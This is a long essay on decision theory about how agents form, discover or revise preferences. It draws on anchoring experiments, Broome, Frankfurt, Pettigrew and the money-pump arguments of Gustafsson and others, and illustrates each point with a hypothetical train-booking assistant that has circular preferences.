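The process begins with behaviour that no goal produced. Newborns turn away from pain, cry when they are hungry, and look at faces more than at scrambled faces. Later, a person looks back on behaviour like this and asks what a coherent agent who acted that way would have been trying to do. The person adopts the answer as a goal and pursues it more deliberately than before. They then interpret the resulting behaviour in the same way, along with the behaviour of parents and leaders.

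Benson-Tilsen thinks this could explain how evolution produced creatures with fairly coherent aims, even though it could not build a concept such as "avoiding death" into a newborn. People avoid pain, injury, illness, loneliness and being trapped, and death resembles an extreme version of all of these. Someone who looks for a single aim behind all this avoidance may settle on staying alive.

Other examples come from psychology. People are much more likely to put a big, ugly sign in their front yard if someone first asked them to display a small sign with a similar message. On the FIAT reading, they conclude from the first step that the cause matters to them. But Benson-Tilsen notes that people also do the opposite, treating a past good deed as permission to act against the same purpose.

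His account of the fear of snakes shows a deeper problem, which is that the hypothesis gives no criterion for choosing between interpretations. Infants pay special attention to snakes without clearly fearing them, while perhaps 40% of adults say they are afraid of them. A child might infer from its own attention that snakes are important, and guess that they are dangerous. Benson-Tilsen asks why the child would not decide that snakes are good to eat, or that human faces, which also hold infants' attention, are a threat. His colleague Sam Eisenstat put it to him that "interpretation needs a criterion". The train assistant needs one too, because three rankings fit its circular comparisons equally well. Fast, middle, slow fits two of the three comparisons and treats the other as a slip, and the same is true of middle, slow, fast and of slow, fast, middle.

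A commenter under the post compared the hypothesis with a theory in the book *On Intelligence*, in which part of the brain plans by predicting what its owner will do. The commenter pointed out that something else must push such a system towards greater agency, or people would keep imitating themselves as babies. The assistant is an example, because the best predictor of its bookings is the £20 rule, including its circular preferences. The assistant will change only if it looks for the *coherent* agent that best fits its log, and nothing in the log justifies limiting the search to coherent agents.

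The same commenter looked for a counterexample to the hypothesis, someone pursuing a complicated goal that neither past behaviour nor imitation could have suggested. Courtship did not qualify because people see others doing it. Christopher Thomas Knight, who went to live alone in the woods, seemed a better candidate. Benson-Tilsen replied that even a first courtship could grow out of smaller instincts, such as feeling good near someone. He called this explanation poor, however, because it seems to imply that people would fall in love with anyone they did a favour for. If the hypothesis can explain nearly any case, it predicts little, and Benson-Tilsen says that calling it a hypothesis may be presumptuous.

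Another commenter thought that he relied too heavily on goals. In the commenter's example, a person who notices that "you do X to me" is like "I do X to you" may start inferring "I should not do X to you" from "you should not do X to me". The person later states this habit as a rule while explaining something to a child. The rule then seems more credible because it explains the person's separate convictions that lying and stealing are wrong, and the person refines it much as a scientist refines a theory. The person gains a new value without ever imagining an agent with a goal. If the commenter is right, people can construct values by reflection without reading a utility function into their past.

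### Why making can look like finding

Benson-Tilsen doesn't settle how a fictitious goal differs from a real one that is unspoken or badly pursued. Someone who thinks "I keep noticing X, so maybe X matters to me" may be inventing a goal, or may be respecting a part of themselves that already cared about X.

A simple model shows why behaviour may not settle the matter. Imagine an assistant with no £20 rule that chooses between a fast and a slow train by consulting its log. After n bookings, k of them on fast trains, it books the fast train with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). It starts at 1/2, and if its first booking is fast, the probability rises to 2/3. Over many trips, its share of fast bookings settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. (Mathematicians know this process as Pólya's urn.)

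A second assistant has a fixed probability p of booking the fast train but does not know p. Any value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and the assistant learns about p by observing its own bookings. The first assistant books fast, fast, slow with probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. For the second, the probability is the average of p²(1 − p) over all values of p, which is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. Every other sequence is also equally probable for both assistants, so an observer cannot tell from the bookings alone whether an assistant is creating its tendency as it books, like the first, or discovering one it always had, like the second.

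We can tell the two assistants apart by intervening. Suppose we toss a coin to choose each assistant's first booking. The rival's p stays the same. The first assistant treats that booking like any other, so it will then book fast trains 2/3 of the time on average if the coin chose fast, and 1/3 of the time if it chose slow.

### Experiments with arbitrary starting points

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec interfered with people's first valuations in much the same way. They showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay for it. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, so the students had a reason to answer carefully.

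Students with above-median numbers offered between 57% and 107% more than the others, depending on the product. These are the average offers for four of the products from the students with the lowest and highest fifths of the numbers:

| | Trackball | Keyboard | Ordinary wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

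Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. Each student's offers looked as if they reflected settled tastes, and the influence of the digits appeared only when the researchers compared students.

The students may just have been unsure what the goods were worth in shops, so Ariely and colleagues turned to an unpleasant noise, which has no market price and which participants had already heard through headphones. Ninety students considered whether they would listen again for a sum made from the first three digits of their social security number, so that 678 became $6.78. They then named the least they would accept for 100, 300 and 600 seconds of noise. Students with low numbers asked for $3.55 on average and those with high numbers for $5.76, and both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer.

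The first sum people considered had a lasting effect on their prices. In another experiment, 44 students priced three different noises after considering 10, 50 and 90 cents, in either rising or falling order. By the third noise, everyone had considered the same three sums. Students who had started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, and those who had started with 90 cents asked for 63, even though they had most recently considered 10 cents. If the students had been treating the sums as evidence, the order should not have mattered. In an auction experiment, bids converged within each group of bidders but remained different between groups that had started from different sums.

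Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices instead of a single value. Someone whose range for an ordinary wine is $5 to $30 might accept or refuse it at $25 for almost any reason. If she accepts, she remembers her choice and prices a better wine above $25. They add that a person who remembered every earlier choice and accepted transitivity would never violate it. Transitive choices may therefore show only that people remember what they chose, not that they had the preferences all along.

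The social security numbers changed the price the students put on the noise but not where they placed it in a ranking of eleven annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk is spoiled. The effect also appeared in a sixth experiment, where 59 participants traded the noise against drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade instead of pricing it. Those who had first considered one minute of noise would tolerate 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, and those who had first considered three minutes would tolerate 162. The size of the effect is uncertain, because Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) repeated the manipulation with ordinary goods and found only very weak anchoring.

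Further experiments, reported in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2005), tested whether people know if an experience is good or bad at all. In one, 146 students heard that their professor would be reading Walt Whitman's poetry for 15 minutes. Half said whether they would pay $2 to attend, and the other half said whether they would attend if they were paid $2. After everyone learned that the reading was free, 35% of the first group wanted to attend, compared with 8% of the second.

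In the next experiment, one group of students said how much they would pay to hear one, three and six minutes of poetry, and the other said how much they would have to be paid to hear it. Both groups named larger sums for longer readings. A utility function fits a student from either group, rising with the length of the reading for one who would pay and falling for one who would have to be paid.

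The wording of the question might have hinted at how good the reading would be. In a third experiment, 81 students first heard a minute of the reading, and they could see that the last digit of their social security number decided which question they answered. Of those asked about paying, 49% would attend for free, compared with 9% of those asked about being paid. On average, both groups still wanted payment, $1.13 in the first group and $4.46 in the second, so the question did not make the average student like the reading. Ariely and colleagues also deliberately chose an ambiguous experience, and they accept that some experiences are clearly good or bad.

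These results suggest that people can have definite preferences along each dimension and still lack a settled rate for trading one against another. The train assistant could be in this position if it likes both speed and savings. If a chance event led it to value an hour at £10, it would rank the slow train first and the fast train last, but a different event could lead it to value an hour at £20 and reverse that order. It would be coherent either way, so its coherence would not be evidence that it had found the right rate.

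### Broome's traveller

Interpretation can affect whether an agent's choices are consistent, as well as which consistent preferences it ends up with. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome describes Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks choosing home over the mountains would be cowardly.

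With three options, Maurice's preferences form a circle. He might reply that staying at home after turning down mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome, since only the first is cowardly. There are then four options, and he can rank them consistently:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Home, having turned down Rome | 4 |
| Rome | 3 |
| Mountaineering | 2 |
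| Home, having turned down mountaineering | 1 |

This ranking includes a preference that Maurice can never act on. He prefers one way of staying at home to the other, but nobody can offer him a choice between the two, because the alternatives on offer determine which one he gets. Broome calls such preferences nonpractical. Maurice's choices can't reveal them directly, so we have to take his word for them or infer them from his reasons.

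Broome counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. So Maurice's choices are transitive if cowardice is a reason to avoid staying at home, and circular if it isn't.

When Maurice brings up cowardice, he may be recognising something he already cared about, or he may be finding an excuse that he then comes to believe. We could test him by having a friend invite him caving. If cowardice now matters to him, he should be reluctant to turn down that invitation too. This would show whether he holds the value or is just making an idle excuse, but not whether he has always held it or adopted it a minute ago.

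### Preferences about preferences

One way to bring reflection back within a utility function is to let the agent rank its possible preferences. A preference about which preferences to have is called a higher-order preference. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug but also wants that desire not to move him to act. Frankfurt thought the ability to form such higher-order attitudes is part of what makes someone a person.

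Richard Jeffrey's "Preference among Preferences" (1974) fits this idea into the framework that he developed with Bolker. "I prefer smoking to abstaining" is a proposition like any other, so an agent can give it a probability and a desirability. Suppose a smoker assigns these desirabilities:

| | Prefers to smoke | Prefers to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Smokes | 4 | 1 |
| Abstains | 2 | 6 |

He is 90% sure that he prefers to smoke, and he thinks he is equally likely to smoke or abstain whichever he prefers. Smoking has a desirability of 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7 and abstaining 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4, so he does prefer to smoke. But "I prefer to smoke" has a desirability of 3, the average of 4 and 2, while "I prefer to abstain" has a desirability of 3.5, the average of 1 and 6, so he would rather be someone who prefers to abstain. A single utility function captures both attitudes, even though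 they might seem inconsistent.

It does so because the smoker already has a complete table. An agent still forming its preferences may not know how much it wants to be one kind of agent or another, and its higher-order preferences can be circular, just as its preferences among trains can. For example, the assistant could prefer being a speed-lover to being a moderate, a moderate to a miser, and a miser to a speed-lover.

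An AI could judge its preferences by consulting its preferences about them, but it would then need a way to judge those too. If it stops at some level, it relies on preferences it has not examined, and if it never stops, it never reaches a ranking to act on. Frankfurt thought that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with one desire. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that higher-order desires are still only desires, so adding them to a conflict doesn't show which desire should prevail. His objection is hard to answer within decision theory, because a utility function can represent one preference as stronger than another but not as more authoritative. Frankfurt's decisive identification may describe how people stop, but in that case the decision creates the preference, and no earlier ranking explains it.

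### Adding the history of reflection to the outcomes

Alternatively, we can keep one fixed utility function by making each outcome include how the agent came to its view. Taking the fast train after reviewing every past booking is then a different outcome from taking it after reviewing only the expensive ones. If the assistant prefers the fast train after one kind of review and the slow train after the other, then in this model it has always preferred the fast train in the first history and the slow train in the second.

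Strohmaier and Messerli discuss a similar strategy in economics, George Stigler and Gary Becker's 1977 attempt to explain changing fashions without a change in people's fundamental wants. On this view, a buyer who gives up shoulder pads has always wanted social distinction and has learned that shoulder pads no longer provide it. This is a real explanation when the underlying want also predicts other things, such as a loss of interest in any style that everyone has adopted.

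Without a link of that kind, the model grows quickly and predicts nothing. If each of ten steps of reflection can go two ways, there are 1,024 histories, so three trains require 3,072 utilities. Twenty steps require more than three million. As with Shah's function, a modeller could assign these utilities only if they already knew what the assistant would choose. Most of the comparisons between histories are also nonpractical, like Maurice's two ways of staying at home.

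An agent can care about its own history in a way that avoids this problem. Suppose the assistant discounts any conclusion it reached after reading an advertisement. This single rule covers a vast number of histories and predicts what the assistant will do after reading a new advertisement. A model can also fit the students' answers in the poetry experiments by making the value of the reading depend on whether they were first asked about paying or being paid. But few students would accept the wording of a question as a reason to enjoy poetry more, so on Broome's test the reading is the same outcome in both cases, and the students' valuations depended on something irrelevant.

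### Theories of preference change

Other theorists accept that preferences change and try to model the change. Franz Dietrich and Christian List's 2013 reason-based theory starts with the properties of each option. At any time, only some properties motivate the agent, and these make up its motivational state M. The agent also has a weighing relation, which ranks sets of properties. The agent likes option x at least as much as option y exactly when x's motivating properties rank at least as high as y's.

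This theory can reproduce the train assistant's circle. Suppose the fast train has the properties "under 3½ hours" and "under 4½ hours", the middle train has only "under 4½ hours", and the slow train has only "under £50". The weighing relation ranks "under £50" first, then the two journey times together, then "under 4½ hours" alone, and no properties last. When two fares are within £20 of each other, only journey times motivate the assistant, so it prefers fast to middle and middle to slow. When the gap is larger, the fare motivates it too, and it prefers slow to fast. Its preferences are transitive within each motivational state, and the circle appears only because the state changes between comparisons.

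The theory therefore represents one kind of reflection, in which an agent starts or stops attending to a reason. It leaves out what makes a reason salient, and the agent cannot revise how it weighs reasons against one another. Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate the second limit with a student called Paris, whose weighing relation ranks any set of properties that includes a lot of mathematics below having no properties at all. No change in what motivates her could lead her to prefer a mathematical course with nothing else in its favour to one taught by a great professor. They also point out that the weighing relation is much like a preference ranking. If so, the theory, like the discovery model, derives changing preferences from a deeper ranking that stays fixed, but the agent's attention changes instead of its information.

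The logician Sven Ove Hansson's model allows for an agent that has not made up its mind. It represents the agent by a set of rankings, and the agent prefers one option to another only if every ranking places the first above the second. When the agent forms a new preference, the model adjusts the set as little as possible, starting with preferences that the agent has marked as open to change. The model shows what else must change, but it takes the new preference as given. Strohmaier and Messerli try to explain why preferences change by adding commitments, which determine how intense an experience has to be to change a preference. Two medical students with the same preferences might see the same patient die, and only the less committed one would switch to physics. Commitments help to explain whether a preference changes, but they don't show whether it should change.

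Richard Pettigrew asks what an agent should do when it expects its preferences to change. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he says he wrote about this problem after trying for a long time to decide whether to adopt a child. His current values might favour staying child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018), he considers existing solutions, including the claim that an agent's utilities never really change, and argues for treating a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. The collective's utility for an outcome is a weighted average, U(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ uᵢ(x), where uᵢ is the utility function of self i and wᵢ is how much that self counts.

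Suppose the assistant cares mainly about speed today and expects to care mainly about money next year. With the utilities from the earlier calculation, and weights of 0.6 for today's self and 0.4 for next year's, the fast train again scores 6 and the slow train 3.2. Here the weights represent how much each self matters, whereas in the earlier calculation they were the assistant's probabilities for two hypotheses about what it already wanted. The assistant cannot discover by reflecting that one self is the real one, so the earlier gain of 3.2 from learning which hypothesis was true disappears.

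Pettigrew's average gives an agent with changing values a single utility function to act on, but the agent needs some way to set the weights. If the assistant sets them by its present preferences, its future selves count only as much as its present self wants them to. Averaging also requires a common scale for the selves' utilities, as it did for the two hypotheses. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs makes that objection, and thinks an agent should simply maximise expected utility by its current beliefs and utilities. Both proposals assume that each self they consult has a utility function. The present self of the assistant that booked three trains in a circle has no utility function, so the assistant can't use either proposal to choose a train until it has resolved the circle in its preferences.

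## Whether a reflecting agent needs transitive preferences

The assistant that booked three trains in a circle needs a reason to make its preferences transitive that it could recognise while they are still circular. The best-known candidate is the money pump. The assistant has no duty to change its preferences just so that decision theorists can give it a utility function.

### A circle of three trains

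Suppose the assistant holds a £70 ticket for the fast train. A dealer exchanges tickets at face value and charges 1p for each exchange.

| Trade | What the £20 rule compares | Total spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | £70.00 |
| Fast for slow | The slow train saves £29.99, so price decides | £40.01 |
| Slow for middle | The middle train costs £15.01 more, so speed decides | £55.02 |
| Middle for fast | The fast train costs £15.01 more, so speed decides | £70.03 |

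The assistant accepts every trade and ends up 3p poorer, holding the ticket it started with. Its rule allows it to repeat the cycle, and a hundred rounds would cost £3.

As an argument that the assistant should change its preferences, the example needs five premises:

1. The agent will pay a little to exchange an option for one it prefers.
2. Someone will offer it the trades.
3. It cannot avoid the loss by looking ahead.
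4. The loss is a loss by its own standards.
5. The remedy is to change its preferences.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives the fullest recent defence of the argument in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). He argues that an agent will pay something for an option it prefers because it prefers that option by some margin, so some payment must be small enough to accept. If even the smallest coin is too much, the dealer can ask the agent to accept a small chance of losing the coin instead.

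It is harder to believe that anyone will offer the trades. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 1% chance of meeting a dealer who could take £5 from it. Its expected loss is 5p, so if revising its preferences would take work worth 10p, it should leave them alone. Gustafsson avoids this objection by making no claim about likely losses. He holds that an agent's rationality can't depend on which situations it happens to meet, so preferences that would force it to act irrationally in some possible situation are irrational in every situation. The dealer is then a test of the preferences and need not exist. He must also know nothing that the agent doesn't, because losing money to a better-informed trader is no sign of irrationality.

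### Looking ahead

An agent that knows all the offers in advance can see what the dealer is doing. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, objects that a rational person would then refuse to trade.

He is right about the example above. The assistant can use backward induction, which means working out its last choice first and reasoning back from there. If it held the middle ticket, it would pay to return to the fast train, so taking the middle ticket would leave it with the fast train and 3p poorer. The assistant prefers the slow train to that outcome, so it stops after the first trade, having paid a penny for a train it likes better than the one it started with.

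Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) that a dealer can exploit such agents too, by repeating the offers they refuse. But that pump relies on predictions about what an agent would do after it had already chosen irrationally, and an agent in that position might reasonably stop trusting its own judgment. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, remove the difficulty. In their version the dealer asks for his money at the start. Applied to the trains, it runs as follows:

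- The assistant can pay 1p to keep its fast ticket and end the dealings.
- If it refuses, the dealer offers the middle ticket in exchange, with no fee.
- If it refuses that as well, he offers the slow ticket, again with no fee.

At the last offer the assistant would take the slow train, because it prefers slow to fast. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to the slow train, so it would accept the middle train, which it prefers. This means that at the first offer it is choosing between the middle train and a fast train that costs a penny extra. It prefers the fast train and pays the penny, although it could have kept its ticket for nothing by refusing all three offers. Under the £20 rule it would pay as much as £5, since a fast train at £75 is still within £20 of the middle train. Gustafsson describes a longer series of offers in which an agent pays over $1,000,000.

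Every choice that backward induction recommends here ends the dealings immediately, so the agent has to trust itself only at points it could reach by choosing rationally. If it could reach the last offer rationally, it would take the slow train there, so refusing the middle train at the second offer would be irrational. It therefore can't reach the last offer rationally. Similarly, if it could reach the second offer rationally, it would take the middle train there, so refusing the first offer would be irrational.

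In 2017 Arif Ahmed proposed a different defence, that an agent should avoid, where it can, any choice that might lead to a result it would not have picked from the full list of options. The assistant would never pick "fast train, a penny poorer" from a list that includes the fast train at the normal price, so it refuses the dealer's first offer. Gustafsson objects with a case in which the assistant is about to draw one of the three tickets, each with a one in three chance. It can pay the dealer 1p before the draw to leave it alone. If it doesn't, the dealer will wait for the draw and then offer, for 2p, whichever ticket the assistant prefers to the one it drew. The assistant would accept in all three cases, so refusing to pay 1p leaves it with the same chances of the same trains and a certain loss of 2p. It would rather have the draw without paying anything, so Ahmed's rule counts against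 both results and can't help it choose between them. The assistant therefore pays the 1p to avoid losing 2p.

### Sticking to a plan

A person who had resolved to keep the fast ticket could refuse all three offers. Edward McClennen called this resolute choice, in which an agent follows a plan because it adopted the plan, even where it would otherwise have chosen differently. Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how adopting a plan could change an agent's later choices, and rejects each as a defence of circular preferences.

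| What adopting a plan does | Gustafsson's reply |
|---|---|
| It leads the agent to act against its later preferences | Choosing against what one prefers, all things considered, is irrational |
| It changes the agent's preferences to match the plan | The agent escapes by giving up the circle, which concedes the argument |
| It removes the agent's ability to depart from the plan | This adds an option that the original situation did not include |
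| It gives the agent a higher-order preference for steadfastness | That preference already belongs among its overall preferences |
| It makes keeping to the plan part of what the agent cares about | A past decision is no reason, by itself, to care about the plan now |
| It settles choices in which the agent has no contrary preference | At the last offer the agent does have a contrary preference |

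These replies are more convincing against some kinds of resoluteness than others. An AI system that can rewrite its own code could remove its ability to depart from a plan before it met any dealer. Gustafsson can reply that its preferences would still fail the test in a situation where rewriting was impossible or too expensive. He is defending money pumps as a test of preferences, and doesn't claim that they are a good way to make money. But an assistant deciding whether to change its preferences may care more about being protected from pumps than about passing the test.

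The dispute is about whether the past should matter. Gustafsson assumes that the rational choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. Once the assistant can no longer keep its penny, the lost penny is a sunk cost, and he thinks it is irrational to care about having been pumped for its own sake. He acknowledges that this restricts what an agent may rationally want, which purely formal decision theory doesn't do. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz accepts that no dealer can exploit a resolute chooser. He argues that rationality still doesn't require resoluteness, because its standards apply to actions one at a time, and he also questions whether an exploitable agent must be irrational. An agent still working out how to choose could reasonably ask why it should judge its actions one at a time.

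### Why the lost penny should count

If the assistant is not resolute and makes the three trades in the first table, it isn't obvious whether it has lost anything by its own standards. The £20 rule doesn't settle this, because both tickets are for the same train and their prices are only 3p apart. To conclude that the assistant has lost something, we have to add that it would rather pay less for the same journey. Gustafsson agrees that money has no special status here, and that an agent that doesn't prefer having more money does nothing irrational by giving it away.

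With that preference added, the circle has four members:

fast at £70 ≻ fast at £70.03 ≻ middle at £55.02 ≻ slow at £40.01 ≻ fast at £70.

Katja Grace argued that her Assistant-Bot wasted a dollar a week by its own standards, but elsewhere she doubts that such waste gives an incoherent agent any reason to change. The agent gave up the money only because it thought each trade was a good one. An observer sees three trades that cost the agent 3p and left it with what it started with. The agent can equally describe them as three improvements in a row, so it is unclear why it should reform because of the loss and disregard the improvements.

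Part of the answer is that the separate improvements don't amount to an overall improvement unless preferences are transitive. The assistant judged slow better than fast, middle better than slow, and fast at £70.03 better than middle. To conclude that it is better off than when it began, it would have to link those three judgments, and whether it may do that is the question at issue. Otherwise, it can only compare the start and the finish directly, and on that comparison it has lost 3p. It can therefore count the round trip as a loss without first accepting transitivity.

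The four comparisons can't all fit one utility function, and nothing said so far gives the one about 3p priority over the rest, so Grace could ask why the assistant shouldn't just stop caring about pennies. The 3p comparison differs from the others because the two fast tickets are identical except in price, so the one the assistant ends up with is worse in one way and better in none. Each of the other comparisons sets speed against money. The assistant could be quite unsure how to weigh an hour against £15 and still have no doubt that it would rather pay less for the same seat. Baumann defends some circular preferences but finds them hard to understand when only one thing matters, as when someone prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach and a peach to a banana purely for the taste.

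This gives the assistant good reason to regret the round trip, but weaker reason to think that any of its comparisons between trains was mistaken, because it could avoid the loss by trading differently without changing any of those comparisons.

Grace makes a more radical argument, that an incoherent agent would have no standards to judge by. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. On a graph of apples against dollars, each attitude gives a set of lines along which the agent is indifferent, and the two sets cross. The agent can reach any point on the graph by moving along one line and then another, without making a trade it minds. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to it, the loaf is worth both one apple and two. Grace suggests that such an agent is implicitly indifferent between everything, much as anything follows from a contradiction in logic.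 It could then judge equally well that becoming more coherent or less coherent would be an improvement. She leaves open whether some incoherence might stay within a limited region. She also observes that slightly incoherent people don't regard everything as equal, and that they seem to become more coherent over time.

The argument starts from an agent that is indifferent between $1 and an apple, and between the apple and $2. It follows that the agent is indifferent between $1 and $2 only if indifference is transitive. If we ask the agent directly, it prefers $2. Baumann similarly points out that circular strict preferences imply that someone prefers an option to itself only if we assume transitivity. For the train assistant, linking up 667 rounds of trading would make a fast ticket at £90.01 preferable to the same ticket at £70. But the two prices differ by more than £20, so an assistant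 comparing the tickets directly would choose the cheaper one even under the £20 rule. The analogy with logic supports attributing these conclusions to the assumption of transitivity, since a contradiction implies everything only under certain rules of inference, and some logicians have built systems without those rules.

Grace's conclusion can also be stated in terms of trades instead of inferences. A dealer could sell the agent an apple for $2 and then buy it back for $1, and the agent would object to neither trade. But this holds only if the agent considers each trade in isolation. An agent that remembered starting with $2 would see that selling the apple back would leave it a dollar poorer, and could decline.

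So the collapse threatens an agent that accepts transitivity but keeps its circular preferences, and that agent has an urgent reason to drop one of its comparisons. An agent that has not accepted transitivity still has definite preferences and can use them to judge possible changes to itself. Grace's second argument therefore doesn't show that this agent's standards have become empty, and the threat of collapse can't persuade it to become transitive.

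### Reasoning towards transitivity

Gustafsson thinks that an agent which escapes the money pump by revising its preferences has learned the lesson of the argument. The lesson is only that the agent shouldn't hold all three preferences at once. Which one to give up is a separate problem, and so is how seeing the conflict could change the agent's preferences.

In "Reasoning with Preferences?" (2006), John Broome takes up the second problem by asking whether reasoning can bring someone's preferences into line with requirements such as transitivity. He distinguishes reasoning about one's attitudes from reasoning with the contents of those attitudes. Someone reasoning about their attitudes might think, "I prefer the fast train to the middle one, the middle one to the slow one, and the slow one to the fast one. Rationality requires transitive preferences, so something has to change." This reasoning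 ends in a belief about their preferences, and someone can believe that they ought to prefer the fast train and still prefer the slow one.

Ordinary reasoning is more direct, because people can do it without thinking about their own beliefs. From "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the match is off", a person comes to believe that the match is off. No sentence expresses a preference for use in reasoning as naturally as these express beliefs. "I prefer fast to middle" reports the preference, and "fast is better than middle" states a belief about value.

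Reasoning with beliefs about value might be enough if preferences follow those beliefs. Baumann reports that Broome has argued elsewhere that "better than" must be transitive because it is a comparative, meaning "has more goodness than". But if "better" only means "preferred by this agent", it is transitive only if the agent's preferences are. If it means something independent of those preferences, the agent could come to believe that the fast train is best without wanting it more. The choice of train may also be a matter of taste, with no fact about which is better.

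An AI system that can edit its preferences could close Broome's gap. Once it believed that it ought to prefer the fast train, it could write that preference into its code. It would still need a reason to make the edit, and Niko Kolodny doubts that coherence is one. In "Why Be Rational?" (2005), he argues that we have no reason to satisfy requirements of coherence for their own sake. In later work he suggests that when someone's attitudes conflict, their reasons already count against at least one of those attitudes. Someone who believes both that a shop is open and that it is closed has evidence against one of these beliefs, and should respond to that evidence.

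Preferences are a hard case for Kolodny's view. An agent's reasons might permit it to prefer the fast train to the middle one, the middle to the slow and the slow to the fast, and each preference might be fine on its own. In that case, either coherence gives the agent a reason to change its preferences, or the agent has no reason to change them. Kolodny's view works better when something outside the agent's preferences counts against one of them. If the user needs every pound for something else, that is a reason to doubt the assistant's willingness to pay £15 extra twice but not £30 extra once, even if the assistant has never noticed that its preferences are circular.

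### Defences of circular preferences

Several philosophers think that some circular preferences need no repair. In Warren Quinn's 1990 puzzle, a man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has settings from 0 to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he may turn it up by one setting in return for $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He always prefers to go up by one. But at setting 1,000 he would be in so much pain that he would gladly give back his $10 million to return to 0. Quinn thought the man should choose a sensible stopping point in advance and keep to it, without having to change these preferences. His solution therefore relies on a form of resolute choice.

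Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels go further and argue that "better than" itself is not transitive. In one version of their argument, a sequence begins with three days of severe torture. At each step the pain becomes slightly milder but lasts much longer, so each state seems worse than the one before. It ends with a hangnail that lasts for an extremely long time, which seems better than the torture. Baumann doubts that anyone can compare the intensity of pain with its duration as precisely as this argument requires. He also objects to Temkin's suggestion that different considerations may matter for different pairs, because a failure of transitivity would be unsurprising if the standard of comparison kept changing.

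Baumann's own example is much closer to the train assistant. Fred can have pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 or saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6. He hardly notices a difference of $2 but minds one of $4. For each pair of options, Baumann assigns numbers to the advantages each has over the other in taste and price, and Fred prefers the one with the higher total.

| Comparison | Taste | Price | Total |
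|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti over pizza | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
| Saltimbocca over spaghetti | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
| Pizza over saltimbocca | −0.6 | 0.799 | 0.199 |

All three totals are positive, so Fred's preferences form a circle. The taste column adds up to zero, because saltimbocca's advantage over pizza is the sum of the two smaller advantages. The price column adds up to 0.797, because Fred minds a $4 difference far more than twice as much as a $2 difference, and this is the only cause of the circle. If he minded it exactly twice as much, the last price advantage would be 0.002, and he would prefer saltimbocca to pizza by 0.598. More generally, if the differences on every criterion add up as they do for taste, the three totals must sum to zero and can't all be positive.

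That can look like a mistake, since someone who ignores $2 twice has ignored $4. Baumann replies that options have no value on their own, only advantages over one another, so Fred has no total to miscalculate. He adds that Fred can't be rationally required to do what he is unable to do, and that his circular preferences result from the choice he faces. The reply is persuasive if a price difference matters to Fred only as part of the comparison between options. It is much less persuasive if he cares about what else the money would buy, because two payments of $2 always leave him with $4 less to spend.

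Baumann thinks circular preferences can be rational only within limits. He keeps transitivity for preferences that depend on a single criterion, and for those that depend on several criteria when differences on all of them add up. He also rules out circles that contain both good and bad options, because someone could then prefer a bad thing to a good one. Within a permitted circle there is no best option, and he thinks a person who has to choose should just pick one.

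Chrisoula Andreou defends the related view that preferences may be circular but "better", understood as "more worth choosing", may not. She also points out that people don't judge options only in pairs. Quinn's man can see that life at setting 1,000 would be terrible and that life at some low setting would be fine. That is enough for him to stop in time, even though he can't tell from this which low setting is best.

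### What an undecided agent can accept

An agent that doubts whether preferences have to be transitive can still work through the dealer's offers. In the pump that begins with a demand for a penny, every step uses a comparison the agent actually makes, and none requires it to chain comparisons. It can verify that four things cannot all hold at once: its circular preferences, a preference for paying less for the same ticket, choosing only by what lies ahead, and never paying for what it could have kept for free.

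If the assistant decides to give up the habit, it could resolve to keep whatever ticket it has, and the dealer would get nothing. But whichever ticket it kept, it would have to refuse a free exchange for one it prefers, and its train would depend on which ticket it started with or on an arbitrary pick. Baumann would find this acceptable, but an agent that wanted its preferences to guide it through a longer series of choices might not.

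Baumann raises another argument, which doesn't involve a dealer, as a problem for his own view. The assistant can choose either of two tickets, and a die roll determines which train each ticket is for.

| Roll | Ticket X | Ticket Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Fast | Middle |
| 3 or 4 | Middle | Slow |
| 5 or 6 | Slow | Fast |

Whatever the die shows, the assistant prefers the train that X gives it, yet both tickets offer the same three trains with the same chances. If it prefers X, it must give up the principle that tickets with identical prospects are equally good. If it is indifferent, it must give up the principle that an option which is better in every case is better overall. Baumann chooses to modify this second principle. Neither principle mentions transitivity, so an agent that finds both more convincing than its preferences among trains has a reason to revise those preferences that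 doesn't assume they should be transitive.

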